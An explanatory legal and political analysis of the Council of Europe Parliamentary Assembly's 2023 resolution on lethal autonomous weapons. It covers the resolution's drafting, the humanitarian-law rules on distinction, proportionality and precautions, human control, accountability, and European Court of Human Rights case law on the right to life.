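# PACE Resolution 2485 (2023) on lethal autonomous weapons and European human rights law

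## What the Assembly adopted, and how

The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE) adopted Resolution 2485 (2023) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) in Strasbourg on 27 January 2023. LAWS are weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. In eighteen paragraphs, the Assembly makes human control the condition for using them lawfully, and calls on governments to agree on a code of conduct and then on a binding treaty. The resolution's title begins *Emergence of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS)* and goes on to mention "their necessary apprehension through European human rights law". The word "apprehension" may confuse English readers because it follows the French *appréhension*. The title means that European human rights law must address these weapons.

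### The institutions and the law

The Council of Europe is an organisation of 46 states that works on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It is older than the European Union and separate from it. Governments act in it through the Committee of Ministers, while national parliaments send some of their members to the Assembly in Strasbourg. Assembly members sit in political groups, debate reports and vote on texts. They also elect the judges of the European Court of Human Rights, and had filled the Danish and Icelandic seats three days before the LAWS debate, according to PACE's *Communication by the Secretary General of the Parliamentary Assembly* (2023). They cannot legislate for the member states, and their resolutions are not binding.

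The Court applies the European Convention on Human Rights, a 1950 treaty that binds every member state. People who believe a state has violated their rights can bring a case against it before the Court, and the state must comply with the judgment. The Assembly's human rights argument begins with Article 2, which protects the right to life.

International humanitarian law (IHL), or the laws of war, limits how the parties to an armed conflict may fight. For example, they must aim their attacks at military targets, not civilians. IHL applies only once an armed conflict exists, whereas human rights law applies at all times. The resolution is based on a report of the same title by Cottier (2023), which covers only armed conflict. Cottier thought that police use of lethal autonomous weapons would need a separate report, and that it did not yet seem to be an issue in the member states.

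Governments discuss LAWS mainly in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1981 United Nations treaty on weapons that may cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. The talks began in 2014, and a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has led them since 2017 (Bruun, *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*). The group is open to all the treaty's parties and decides by consensus, so a single state can hold up an agreement.

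### Which weapons the text covers

The Assembly took its definition of LAWS, in paragraph 2, from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that watches over IHL. The definition covers "any weapon system with autonomy in its critical functions", meaning one that selects targets (searches for, detects, identifies and tracks them) and attacks them (uses force against, neutralises, damages or destroys them) without human intervention.

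The wording comes from a paper that the ICRC submitted to a CCW meeting of experts in April 2016, which Cottier cited in the footnotes to the committee's version of his report. He also gave the definition used by both Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, and the United States Department of Defense, which covers weapons that, once activated, select and engage targets with no further intervention by an operator. The two definitions are nearly the same. Cottier valued the breadth of the ICRC's version because lawyers could use it to identify the range of weapons to consider before deciding which of them raised a legal problem.

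Paragraph 2 excludes remote-controlled systems, in which a human keeps control throughout, and automatic systems that follow a program so fixed that their action is "totally predictable". Armed drones therefore fall outside the resolution. According to Cottier, a drone may fly a pre-programmed route or even track a target by itself, but a human always chooses the target or decides to use lethal force. He classifies anti-personnel mines as automatic, not autonomous.

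These exclusions are not the ICRC's. In the draft that went to the plenary, the quotation from the ICRC closes before the sentence that contains them, and that sentence begins as an inference ("LAWS, therefore, are neither..."). The adopted text has no quotation marks, so the whole paragraph can easily be mistaken for the ICRC's view. The exclusion of automatic systems is also hard to apply. Later in the same report, Cottier observed that even "deterministic" systems raise concerns about unpredictability, because the result depends on the surroundings at the moment of the attack, and the user does not know beforehand when or where that will be. A mine, for example, has a simple mechanism, but the person who lays it does not know who will step on it. For the exclusion to cover any weapon, "totally predictable" has to describe the mechanism and not its consequences.

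In his report, Cottier sorted weapons by degree of autonomy using three categories from Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The resolution does not include these categories.

With a human *in the loop*, the weapon engages only specific targets that a person has chosen. Cottier gave the example of guided munitions. The technology helps the operator hit the target, but whoever launches the weapon knows what it is meant to strike. With a human *on the loop*, the weapon selects and engages targets by itself while a person supervises and can stop it. At least 30 countries had defensive systems of this kind for attacks that arrive too fast for anyone to approve each shot. With the human *out of the loop*, nobody can intervene once the weapon is running. Cottier gave no example of this last category, but elsewhere he said the most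 likely early autonomous weapon was a loitering munition, which circles over a wide area, searches for targets and destroys those it finds.

An autonomous munition differs from an ordinary "fire-and-forget" homing missile in how specifically a person chooses the target before launch. Both fly without human help once launched, but a person has already picked the target or group of targets that the missile will hit. The person who launches an autonomous munition has chosen only a general class of target and an area to search.

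The definition is least helpful for supervised systems. A missile-defence battery that selects and engages incoming rockets under human supervision performs both critical functions, so it appears to meet the ICRC's test. Cottier placed such systems "mid-way", because they have the characteristics of LAWS but a human can halt them. He also wrote, of autonomous weapons in general, that a power to deactivate them might remain during a mission, which would put some supervised systems inside the class. The question already mattered in practice at the time of the plenary debate, when Olena Khomenko, a Ukrainian member, told the Assembly that Ukraine was actively using tools with humans in the loop and was coming to use weapons with humans on the loop.

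### From the motion to the vote

The resolution began with a motion by the French deputy Fabien Gouttefarde. Gouttefarde, Bardell and colleagues (2019) tabled it as Doc. 14945 on 4 July 2019, under the title that the report and the resolution later kept. Its 26 signatories, 14 of them French, came from several political groups. They warned of a race between military powers, used the three loop categories to show how hard a legal definition would be, and called the definition in the European Commission's new ethics guidelines for AI "ambiguous and hazardous". Cottier similarly objected in the report that the Commission's experts had included weapons long in use. The signatories also wrote that a majority of UN member states had laid down a prohibition in principle in 2018, but Cottier did not repeat this claim and described states as still divided, with no treaty specifically on the subject.

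Cottier's report gives two dates for the Assembly's referral of the motion to its Committee on Legal Affairs and Human Rights. The header has 27 January 2020, and the first paragraph of the explanatory memorandum has 4 July 2019. The records of the Bureau, the Assembly's steering body, show that the header is correct. The July date is the date of the motion itself. On 30 September 2019 the Bureau only consulted the legal committee on "possible follow-up" (Trisse, 2019, *Activities of the Assembly's Bureau and Standing Committee (30 September 2019)*). It sent the motion to the committee for a report on 27 January 2020 (Kox, 2020, *Activities of the Assembly's Bureau and Standing Committee (27 January 2020)*).

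Gouttefarde became the committee's rapporteur, the member who prepares a report and a draft text for the others to vote on. He had already co-written a report on the same weapons for the French National Assembly's defence committee, *Rapport d'information* (de Ganay and Gouttefarde, 2020). On 5 November 2021 the legal committee heard four experts: the roboticists Raja Chatila and Noel Sharkey, Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, who chaired a French research ethics committee, and Jean-Baptiste Jeangène Vilmer, who directed a French military research institute. Jeangène Vilmer doubted that the major powers would accept a ban and favoured a code of conduct, an idea that later appeared in the resolution.

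Gouttefarde then resigned as rapporteur, and on 23 June 2022 the committee appointed Damien Cottier, a Swiss liberal, in his place. Cottier told the plenary that the report was "essentially the work" of Gouttefarde, according to the verbatim record, PACE's *vendredi 27 janvier 2023 matin* (2023). When another member thanked him for it, he redirected the thanks to Gouttefarde and to Günter Schirmer of the secretariat. One small sign of Gouttefarde's authorship is that the report's account of the November 2021 hearing opens with the words "I organised", although Cottier did not take over until seven months later.

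The committee adopted the draft resolution unanimously in Paris on 14 November 2022. The vote is limited evidence of broad support because Cottier, who also chaired the committee, had noted the lack of a quorum when he opened the meeting, according to PACE's *Synopsis of the meeting held in Paris on 14 November 2022* (2022). Davor Ivo Stier of Croatia took the chair for this item, presumably because Cottier was presenting his own report. The report appeared as Doc. 15683 on 9 January 2023.

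The Assembly took up the draft resolution on the last morning of the January session and finished with it in under an hour. Eleven members spoke after Cottier's introduction. None asked the Assembly to reject the text, but they wanted different things from it. Pierre-Alain Fridez, a Swiss socialist, saw a ban as the only option. Christophe Lacroix of Belgium, for the Socialist group, refused to make human rights depend on military competitiveness. Vladimir Vardanyan of Armenia, for the European People's Party, would have liked a ban but thought it impossible. He also objected to the acronym LAWS, fearing that people would one day use the word "laws" more often for the weapons than for legislation.

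The Assembly accepted one of five proposed amendments. Amendment 2 passed without a separate vote because the committee had approved it unanimously and nobody objected. Amendments 1, 3 and 4 were also decided without a separate vote, and were rejected because the committee had opposed each by a two-thirds majority. Only Amendment 5, on how strictly to word the draft's central requirement of human control, went to a vote of the full Assembly, which rejected it. The committee had been unanimous on the draft in November, but it rejected this amendment by what André Gattolin, speaking for the committee, called "a very small majority".

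The resolution itself needed a simple majority and got one, but the margin is unclear. The verbatim record contains the result without the figures, and *Rapport d'information* (Bouyx, 2023), the French delegation's account of the session, reports only that the Assembly adopted the text. Neither source indicates whether the vote was unanimous or close.

### A resolution and no recommendation

Resolution 2485 has no companion recommendation, although some descriptions mention one. Doc. 15683 contains a single draft resolution, and PACE's *Texts adopted by the Assembly* (2023) lists four recommendations from that session, all on other subjects: foreign fighters of Daesh (Islamic State) and their families (2244), the Council of Europe's coming summit in Reykjavik (2245), the environmental impact of armed conflicts (2246), and the Istanbul Convention on violence against women (2247).

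Under Rule 25.1 of the Assembly's rules, which Bouyx summarises, a resolution either decides a matter within the Assembly's own powers or expresses a view for which the Assembly alone is responsible. A recommendation is a proposal to the Committee of Ministers on something that governments, not the Assembly, have the power to carry out. In Recommendation 2244, for example, the Assembly invited the Committee of Ministers to draft guidance on deradicalisation and to consider giving the Council of Europe's counter-terrorism committee a specific legal question to examine. The definition in Rule 25.1 does not cover replies, but by long-standing practice the Committee of Ministers adopts a written reply to the Assembly's recommendations. A recommendation on LAWS would therefore have obtained a joint position from the member governments, even if only a cautious or evasive one.

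The Assembly often adopts a resolution and a recommendation on the same subject, as it did for three of that session's four recommendations. The nearest comparison is the pair on environmental damage in armed conflicts, adopted two days before the LAWS text. In that pair, the Assembly urged the Council of Europe to take the lead in creating new legal instruments. Cottier gave no reason for not proposing a recommendation on LAWS. The most likely reason is that he and the committee wanted the rules negotiated in Geneva, where states represent themselves and the Committee of Ministers has no seat. That explains less well why the Assembly also left the Committee of Ministers out of paragraph 18, which raises the possibility of work within the Council of Europe if the Geneva talks fail. The Assembly addressed that invitation to individual states, and no organ of the Council of Europe had to answer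 it.

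## The laws of war, human control and responsibility

In paragraph 6, the Assembly tied the lawfulness of LAWS above all to three rules of IHL. Distinction permits attacks on combatants and military objectives, but never on civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack, even on a lawful target, if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Precautions in attack require those who plan or carry out an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose methods that keep civilian harm low, and to cancel the attack if it turns out to be unlawful. Nobody disputes that these rules govern autonomous weapons, as the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, SIPRI (2023), observed, but how to apply them remains partly unclear or contested.

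### Distinction

In paragraph 6.1, the resolution's most favourable statement about LAWS, the Assembly held that they could comply with the principle of distinction if they were "well designed and programmed to execute surgical strikes aimed solely at military targets". Cottier had reached this view by separating weapons that are indiscriminate by nature from weapons that someone uses indiscriminately. A biological weapon is indiscriminate wherever it is used. But he noted that the International Court of Justice, in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, did not rule out that even nuclear weapons could respect distinction, for example against a military target in a vast desert. On this reasoning, if LAWS are built for precision, an unlawful strike in one situation would not make the whole category unlawful.

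That is a reasonable argument against banning every autonomous weapon on grounds of distinction alone, but it assumes that a weapon that hits its targets precisely will also select lawful ones. A munition can land within a metre of the truck it was aimed at and still fail the requirement of distinction because the truck was not a lawful target.

Cottier acknowledged the difficulty in paragraph 46 of his report, where he wrote that judgments about both distinction and proportionality rest on values and on a reading of the situation, not on numbers. He repeated this to the plenary, according to PACE's verbatim record. His source, a study by SIPRI (2020) and the ICRC, made the point about all three rules, but paragraph 6.2 of the resolution applies it only to proportionality. Cottier gave no reason for leaving distinction out. Including it would have made paragraph 6.2 hard to reconcile with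 paragraph 6.1.

There is a case for treating distinction and proportionality differently. Proportionality always involves weighing unlike things, whereas some targets are easy to classify and stay that way. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) gives the example of a weapon that responds to the sonar signature, shape and course of an enemy submarine. A merchant ship is unlikely to trigger such a weapon. Submarines, tanks and military radars are military objectives "by nature". A utility truck that soldiers have taken over is a military objective only while they use it, and families may be fleeing in trucks of the same shape.

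Recognising which people are protected is harder still. IHL protects combatants who are wounded or surrendering, and a soldier's status can change within seconds. States do not agree on a single sign of surrender. Some treat a white flag as surrender and others as a request to negotiate. The ICRC warned that a soldier putting down a rifle and raising both hands may look to a sensor much like one about to shoulder it and fire. Cottier wrote that any LAWS must be able to protect wounded and surrendering combatants, but the resolution does not mention them.

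Paragraph 6.1 is therefore defensible for weapons that attack only objects, such as warships and radars. But the Assembly did not limit it to those weapons, and for weapons that attack people it rests largely on faith. In the debate, Cottier argued that machines could be more accurate than soldiers, who get tired and irritable. It is fair to compare machines with soldiers, who also misread surrenders. But he offered no test results, and better aim does not help a weapon recognise a surrender.

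### Proportionality

PACE took a firmer line on proportionality. It said the assessment requires human judgment, "which is unique", and so "at least a minimum degree of human control is indispensable". Cottier reasons that the weapons work by comparing sensor readings with a pre-programmed target profile. A program can match a shape or a heat signature, but nobody can state in numbers what a military advantage is worth or how many civilian deaths would be excessive for it, so there is no threshold to program.

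SIPRI accepted that people may rely on statistical tools but reported that, for many experts, the calculation is not itself the assessment the law requires. An optimist might still argue that commanders already use such tools and that a machine could one day imitate their judgments well enough. Cottier also recorded an argument that does not depend on the state of technology, namely that even if machines could weigh civilian deaths lawfully, humans ought to validate the result because it is a moral judgment. He attributed this argument to "some", but in paragraph 8 the Assembly adopted it as its own view and changed "ought" to "must".

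Cottier suggested that the system could pass its estimate to a person, who would then decide whether to attack. This would satisfy the rule, but a weapon that waits for a person's decision does not attack without human intervention, so it falls outside the resolution's definition of LAWS. For a weapon that meets the definition to be lawful, someone has to make the judgment before launch, when the target, time and place of the strike are still unknown.

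The ICRC accepts this and concludes that, at activation, the user must assess every strike the weapon could make, across the whole area and period in which it is active. Some strikes can share a justification. For example, a commander who sends loitering munitions against enemy radars, as part of a larger attack on the air-defence system, may judge the advantage of each strike in light of the whole attack. Strikes without such a connection each need their own justification. The user can make this assessment only if strict limits keep the number of possible outcomes small, so the phrase "a minimum degree of human control" understates what is required.

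### Precautions in attack

Paragraph 6.3 concerns the duty to take precautions in attack. The adopted English text uses the term "the precautionary principle", which is more familiar from environmental law, while the committee's draft had "the principle of precaution". The Assembly required that the weapon's course of action be predictable and that users be able to adjust or nullify its effects if necessary.

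Cottier had asked only that LAWS be predictable "to some extent", a qualification that the resolution lacks. The qualification mattered because he also thought that every LAWS raised some concern about unpredictability. Neil Davison, an ICRC adviser, distinguished reliability from predictability in a 2017 collection from the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs. Reliability is how consistently a machine works as intended, and predictability is knowledge of how it will function in given circumstances and what effects will follow. A munition may reliably strike anything with a certain heat signature even though its user does not know what will have that signature in an hour. States readily agree on the general requirement. *Convergences in state positions on human control* (2023), by Automated Decision Research, found that all five working papers submitted to the GGE in March 2023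 referred to predictability or reliability.

Even with a predictable weapon, the user can cancel an attack only with information from the target area, a working link to the weapon and enough time. The ICRC wants designers to provide for monitoring, intervention and deactivation, and wants weapons without these features to destroy or neutralise themselves, with a backup that switches them off. It also rejects speed as an excuse for being unable to intervene. If another feasible weapon would let a person intervene and reduce civilian harm, the rule may require the attacker to use that weapon instead.

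The law requires only what is feasible, and soldiers already use missiles they cannot recall. Defenders of autonomous munitions can cite both points, but the person who fires such a missile has chosen what it will hit.

### The Red Cross position

In May 2021, twenty months before the Assembly voted, the ICRC recommended new binding rules, according to the International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent's *Towards a Movement position on autonomous weapons*. The ICRC proposes a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and on those designed or used to attack people directly. All others could attack only objects that are military by nature, within limits on duration, area and scale, in places without civilians or civilian objects, and under effective human supervision. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International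 Humanitarian Law* (2026), the latest edition of its position paper, repeats these proposals.

The Assembly adopted the ICRC's definition of LAWS but not its recommendations. Under the two-tier approach, it regards weapons as unlawful when they operate "completely outside any human control and a responsible chain of command". It does not distinguish between attacks on people and attacks on objects. The ICRC would ban a munition that autonomously targets soldiers, even within a responsible chain of command, whereas the Assembly would regulate it.

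The ICRC cites current practice to support its position. Armed forces generally use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and ships, mostly where there are no civilians, and almost always with an operator who can intervene. The ICRC also cites the history of landmines, which it regards as rudimentary autonomous weapons. States restricted mines in 1980 and again in 1996, and in 1997 most of them banned anti-personnel mines while leaving anti-vehicle mines lawful. Cottier rejected the comparison in the debate, arguing that mines are indiscriminate while LAWS might be precise.

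The ICRC acknowledges that existing law leaves some questions open and that states disagree about the limits it already imposes. The ICRC's proposed ban on anti-personnel systems would be new law, so the Assembly could decline to endorse it without misstating the present rules. The resolution's failure to mention surrendering and wounded soldiers is harder to excuse, because IHL already protects them.

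### Control at design, activation and operation

The Assembly declared in paragraph 7 that "the crucial point is human control". It named significant control, effective control and appropriate levels of human judgment as possible standards. "Significant" presumably follows the French *significatif*, since the usual English term is "meaningful". The Assembly then divided control into three stages, a scheme that Cottier had taken almost word for word from Davison.

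At the design stage, engineers decide what the weapon will recognise as a target, test it in realistic conditions, and build in limits and ways to supervise it or switch it off. At activation, a commander or operator decides to use it for a particular purpose, and has to know how it works and what risks civilians in the area face. During operation, the weapon selects and attacks targets, and a person may be able to intervene.

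In paragraph 26 of his report, Cottier listed the settings that determine whether the weapon stays within the law:

- the task
- the type of target
- the type of force and munitions, with their effects
- the environment
- the weapon's mobility
- the length of the operation
- the level of supervision and the ability to intervene after activation

The designers fix most of these, and the user can set or adjust some at launch. This is the most concrete account of human control in the report, and the Assembly left it out of the resolution.

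A hypothetical case shows what the settings do. An army sends a loitering munition to search twenty square kilometres of farmland for armoured vehicles over two hours. Reconnaissance finds no civilians, but fifty minutes after launch, families leaving a shelled village drive into the area in buses and on tractors.

Years earlier, the engineers should have found out whether a bus seen from above through smoke can match the target profile. If it can, they need to narrow the profile or forbid the weapon's use near roads. At activation, the commander has to consider who might arrive as well as who is already there. When there is fighting near a village, the commander can foresee that villagers may flee, and could cut the search to ten minutes, confine it to one field or choose another weapon.

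Once the families arrive, the munition might misidentify a bus as a troop carrier, which would be a failure of distinction. It might also correctly identify a tank with three buses queuing beside it. Better image recognition would prevent the first error but would not help in the second case, where the question is whether the attack is proportionate. An operator watching through a video link could see the buses and would have to call off a strike that would clearly be disproportionate. Without a link, nobody could see them or stop the strike, and a court could examine only the decisions people made before the buses came. Davison used much the same kind of weapon, one that searches a wide area for a long time without supervision or communication, to show when a commander may be unable to follow the three rules.

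### How much the commander must know

The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a campaign group, set a high standard for that commander, who would need "full contextual and situational awareness of the target area" and the ability to react to any change since the attack was planned. In the farmland example, only live observation would meet that standard.

Cottier found this unrealistic. Drawing on Horowitz and Scharre, he pointed out that since the catapult, if not earlier, soldiers have attacked places they could not see at the time. Such a strict test would outlaw weapons long in use, including some that drastically reduce civilian casualties. He told the plenary that states would ignore criteria disconnected from the realities of war. He preferred to require "adequate" information, a term from the London NGO Article 36, which shares its name with the treaty article on weapons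 reviews. The person needs to know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to judge whether the attack is lawful, and may rely on others in the chain of command, but not blindly.

The catapult is a good argument against requiring "full" human control, but it does little to show how much control is enough. The crew could not see over the wall, but they had chosen the wall, and the stone landed within seconds. A person who launches a munition that searches for its target knows neither where nor when it will strike. Long use has also not always prevented a weapon from being banned, as the treaty on anti-personnel mines shows.

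### "Must", "may" and Amendment 5

Paragraph 7 ends with an unqualified demand that human control of lethal weapons "must be maintained" from design through to use. The sub-paragraphs use much weaker wording. Control "can be exercised" at the design stage and "may also be exerted" at activation, and "it may be thought necessary" to exert more during operation.

Redrafting explains part of the difference. Davison used "can" to describe where control is possible, but added that it "will be necessary" to retain the ability to control the weapon during operation if its performance and the limits set before launch are insufficient to ensure compliance with IHL. Cottier changed this into a need to define the conditions in which that ability must remain. The Assembly kept only the description of where control is possible.

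One might argue that the passages are consistent because the limits set before launch still apply to the weapon, so control continues throughout without anyone having to act at each moment. That reading is hard to reconcile with paragraph 6.3, which requires users to be capable of adjusting or nullifying a weapon's effects. It would place the munition over the farmland under human control when the buses arrive, even if it has no link to anyone.

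To remove the doubt, Björn Leví Gunnarsson, an Icelandic member with a background in computer science, proposed replacing all three sub-paragraphs with one sentence requiring human control "during all activation and throughout all execution of LAWS functions" (Amendment 5, in PACE's compendium of amendments, *Emergence of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS)*, 2023). He objected to the word "may" and told the Assembly that a human should always operate the part of the system that attacks. Automated Decision Research recorded that the Non-Aligned Movement had taken a similar position in Geneva, where it wanted all weapons under direct human control and supervision at all times.

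Cottier replied that Gunnarsson had misread the text's structure. He said that paragraph 7 described how the weapons work, while the recommendations came in paragraph 13. He also objected that deleting three paragraphs would weaken the text. The plenary rejected the amendment, as the committee had narrowly done.

Paragraph 7 contains the strongest "must" in the resolution, and even its sub-paragraphs impose duties, so the claim that it only describes is unconvincing. The sub-paragraphs say that design decisions "must ensure" that the weapon can be used lawfully, and that the decision to activate it "must be based on" sufficient knowledge. Paragraph 13 calls for control throughout the life cycle, but only "appropriate" control, which is less than Gunnarsson wanted.

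Cottier's argument about the deletion was stronger, because the amendment would have removed those duties along with the weak verbs. The amendment also did more than clarify the text. If a human must operate every attack, the weapon is not autonomous under paragraph 2, so the amendment came close to banning LAWS altogether. Adding a sentence to 7.3 that required a means of intervention would have been a smaller change, but nobody proposed it.

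### Who answers for an unlawful attack

During the debate, the Ukrainian member Pavlo Bakunets imagined future war criminals defending themselves by saying, "It was all robots, it was not us." The Assembly rejected that defence in paragraph 8, which treats the person who uses an autonomous weapon to commit a war crime as the perpetrator and the weapon as the tool. In paragraph 10, on malfunctions, it said that investigators should be able to trace an unlawful act to the people behind the weapon's design, manufacture, programming or deployment and, ultimately, to the state that used it.

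The commander is the most obvious candidate for criminal liability. Cottier thought commanders would certainly be liable if they activated a weapon that could not operate lawfully in its surroundings. They might also be liable if they knowingly and recklessly launched one whose effects they could not reasonably foresee. Programmers would be liable if they intentionally made a weapon that violated IHL.

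The difficulty is proving intent. Cottier reported the argument that a military superior is responsible for a subordinate's crime only if he or she knew of it and failed to prevent it, or failed to punish it afterwards. Few commanders, according to this argument, will understand a weapon's programming well enough to have known. This treats the weapon like a soldier. If it is a tool, as the Assembly held, responsibility depends on what the commander knew and risked when launching it. If the weapon is unpredictable, it is harder to prove that the commander foresaw the deaths but easier to prove that launching it was reckless.

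That only partly closes the gap. Suppose the munition hits a bus. If the commander knew that families were about to use the road and launched without a link, there is a case for recklessness. If a programmer knowingly concealed test failures, suspicion would shift to the programmer. But if everyone acted carefully and a sensor failed in an unforeseen way, there may be no guilty individual.

The manufacturer might then owe compensation under national product liability law. Cottier stressed that this liability is civil and domestic, and that companies are not formally bound by IHL. The state remains responsible for violations by its armed forces, and for using a weapon without adequate design, testing or review. The Assembly proposed to settle responsibility for malfunctions by asking whether there had been "adequate human control". But it had left open whether anyone must be able to intervene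 after launch, so it is unclear how the test applies to a munition with no link to an operator.

Much therefore depends on checks made before a weapon is used. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) requires states that study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Cottier relied on this duty, although paragraph 53 of his report misprints the article number as 26. The Assembly did not cite the article, but it gave the state using the weapons "a particular responsibility" to test them in advance and to verify the contexts in which their use is lawful.

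Autonomy makes the review more demanding. Davison argued that reviewers need a very high level of confidence in the weapon, because the commander has to judge an attack earlier than with a weapon under direct control. The ICRC considers a new review necessary if machine learning changes how a system selects or attacks targets. A weapon that keeps learning after launch could therefore need a new review in the middle of an attack. Even rigorous reviews would not be enough for the ICRC, because each state reviews its own weapons and states disagree about what the law requires.

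## What the right to life requires

PACE addressed Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights in a single sub-paragraph, 6.4. It held that the duty to protect the right to life by law requires each state to define the limited circumstances in which it authorises the use of LAWS. The European Court of Human Rights had ruled only on other types of weapons, but PACE considered that the standards for LAWS should be no less strict.

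Most of the reasoning, which Cottier set out in about ten paragraphs of his report, comes from *Meaningful Human Control of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Musco Eklund, 2020), a master's degree project at the Swedish Defence Research Agency. Musco Eklund collected the definitions of human control that states and campaigners had proposed, then asked what Article 2 would add to them. Several of Cottier's paragraphs follow a chapter of the project almost word for word. Although it is student work, the project treats the law carefully, with a "probably" attached to most predictions about the Court. But Musco Eklund concluded that the concept of meaningful human control was still too poorly defined to form the basis of any regulation, which is awkward for a resolution that calls human control "the crucial point".

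### Rules on weapons

The Court has developed the duty to legislate mainly in cases about police firearms. National rules must make the use of a gun depend on a careful assessment of the situation and must include safeguards against avoidable accidents. In *Makaratzis* (2004), a Greek case about a police chase, the Court objected that unclear rules had left officers with too much "autonomy of action". Musco Eklund reasoned from such cases that the Court was unlikely to require less of autonomous weapons. Cottier repeated this as a reasonable forecast, and the Assembly then demanded that autonomous weapons meet at least the same standard.

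The main authority on weapons is the European Court of Human Rights' *Tagayeva and Others v. Russia* (2017). In September 2004, armed militants took about 1,100 people hostage in a school in Beslan, in southern Russia. The siege left 334 people dead, 184 of them children, and Russian forces had fired tank cannon, grenade launchers and flame-throwers at the school, according to IBTimes UK. The Court accepted that the decision to use lethal force was justified, but found a breach of Article 2 because the forces had used indiscriminate weapons. It also held that Russia's weak legal framework had contributed.

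Cottier relied on a passage in which the Court required domestic rules to exclude weapons with "unwarranted consequences", and he connected it to the need for predictable weapons under human control. The inference is fair up to a point. A state that issued autonomous munitions to its forces without rules on where, when and against whom to use them would be in much the same position as Russia at Beslan. But the judgment gives less guidance on what those rules should contain. A flame-thrower fired into a building full of hostages is obviously indiscriminate, whereas an autonomous weapon might strike very precisely and still select the wrong person. Paragraph 6.4 does not fill this gap, because nothing in it except the word "limited" would stop a parliament from passing a permissive law.

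### Absolute necessity, in peace and in war

Article 2 allows potentially lethal force only if it is "no more than absolutely necessary" for one of three purposes: defending a person from unlawful violence, making a lawful arrest or preventing a detainee's escape, or lawfully putting down a riot or insurrection. This test is stricter than the "necessary in a democratic society" test for interfering with most other rights. Because the first purpose covers only the defence of people, Musco Eklund concluded that nobody could justify killing to protect an autonomous weapon.

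Read literally, Article 2 would outlaw much of what soldiers do in war. IHL permits an attack on enemy soldiers asleep in their barracks, for example, but such an attack serves none of Article 2's three purposes. The Court therefore reads Article 2 in the light of IHL. Cottier cited two cases, neither of which was about the choice of a weapon: *Varnava and Others v. Turkey* (2009), about people who disappeared during Turkey's military operations in Cyprus in 1974, and *Hassan v. the United Kingdom* (2014), about a man whom British forces detained in Iraq. In *Hassan* the Court held that the safeguards of the European Convention continue to apply in an international armed conflict, but are interpreted against the background of IHL.

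Cottier accepted that IHL takes precedence in armed conflict as the more specific law. He did not say that "absolute necessity" may therefore add little where IHL already permits a strike on enemy soldiers. His report is about armed conflict, but it takes its strictest standards from his three main cases, which concern a hostage crisis, a planned arrest and the policing of a border. None of them involved armies fighting each other.

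Cases that Cottier did not use partly answer this objection. Musco Eklund explained that the Court judged Russia's bombing in Chechnya by ordinary peacetime standards, partly because Russia had declared neither martial law nor a state of emergency. In *Isayeva, Yusupova and Bazayeva v. Russia* (2005), the Court found a violation of the right to life. Neither the pilots nor the air controller who directed them knew that there was a humanitarian corridor for civilians that day. Peacetime standards can therefore apply to attacks by military aircraft in an internal conflict. The facts also resemble a situation in which an autonomous munition flies over a road that refugees have just begun to use. In both cases, information about the civilians exists but never reaches the person or machine selecting the target.

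Lawyers are still working out how the two bodies of law combine. In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany (2025) offers a new analysis of how they intersect for autonomous weapons and asks how far the argument applies to other military AI already in use.

### Gibraltar and the duty to plan

In March 1988 British soldiers shot dead three members of the Irish Republican Army (IRA) in Gibraltar. Their superiors had told them that a car bomb was in place, that any of the three could set it off by pressing a button, and that they would probably do so if challenged. In fact the three were unarmed and had no detonator, and there was no bomb in the car. In *McCann and Others v. the United Kingdom* (1995), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that the soldiers had honestly believed they had to shoot to save lives. It held that their actions did not violate the right to life, but that the way the authorities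 had organised the operation did.

The authorities let the three suspects cross the border when they could have arrested them, and gave little thought to the possibility that the suspects were only on reconnaissance. A soldier who was not an explosives expert looked over the parked car from outside and reported a suspected bomb, but his report was passed to the other soldiers as a definite identification. The soldiers who opened fire had been trained to keep shooting until the suspect was dead. In the Court's view, presenting guesses to them as certainties made lethal force "almost unavoidable".

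The judges split ten to nine. The dissenters warned against hindsight and argued that, with so many lives at risk, the authorities had to assume the worst for safety's sake. The narrow vote matters less now than it did in 1995, because the Court has since found violations over poor planning in other cases, including those from Chechnya.

Cottier inferred, with Musco Eklund, that the Court would probably require even stricter planning before the launch of a weapon that can start an attack by itself. This is the best-supported step in his argument. Soldiers who approach a suspect may notice that their briefing was wrong, but an autonomous munition has only the target profile and limits that people gave it. Any margin for error the mission needs must therefore be built in before launch.

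### A mistaken killing after launch

Cottier also argued that a state probably could not excuse a mistaken killing by an autonomous weapon as an honest mistake, because a machine has no beliefs and a commander's belief at launch may be out of date by the time the weapon strikes. He allowed an exception where an operator supervises the weapon and understands the scene well enough to form a genuine belief at the relevant time.

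Suppose security forces, outside any armed conflict, learn that a group plans to drive a lorry bomb into a city. A commander sets a loitering munition to strike any lorry of a certain model and launches it over the approach road. Forty minutes later, it destroys a removal lorry of that model and kills the driver.

At ten o'clock, the commander honestly believed that a lorry of that kind on that road would be carrying the bomb. At twenty to eleven, nobody was looking at the removal lorry, so nobody had any belief about it. The soldiers in Gibraltar, by contrast, fired at particular people because of what they thought those people were about to do.

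The state could reply that the only human decision was the launch, and that the belief behind it was honest. *Armani Da Silva v. the United Kingdom* (2016), a European Court of Human Rights case about a man whom London police shot after mistaking him for a suicide bomber, gives this some support. The Court confirmed that "good reasons" for a belief should be assessed subjectively, from the position of the person who held it. But the officers formed their belief and fired within moments, so the Court did not have to decide what happens when forty minutes separate the belief from the use of force. The gap hardly matters for a missile that lands within seconds, but the state's reply becomes weaker the longer the munition searches.

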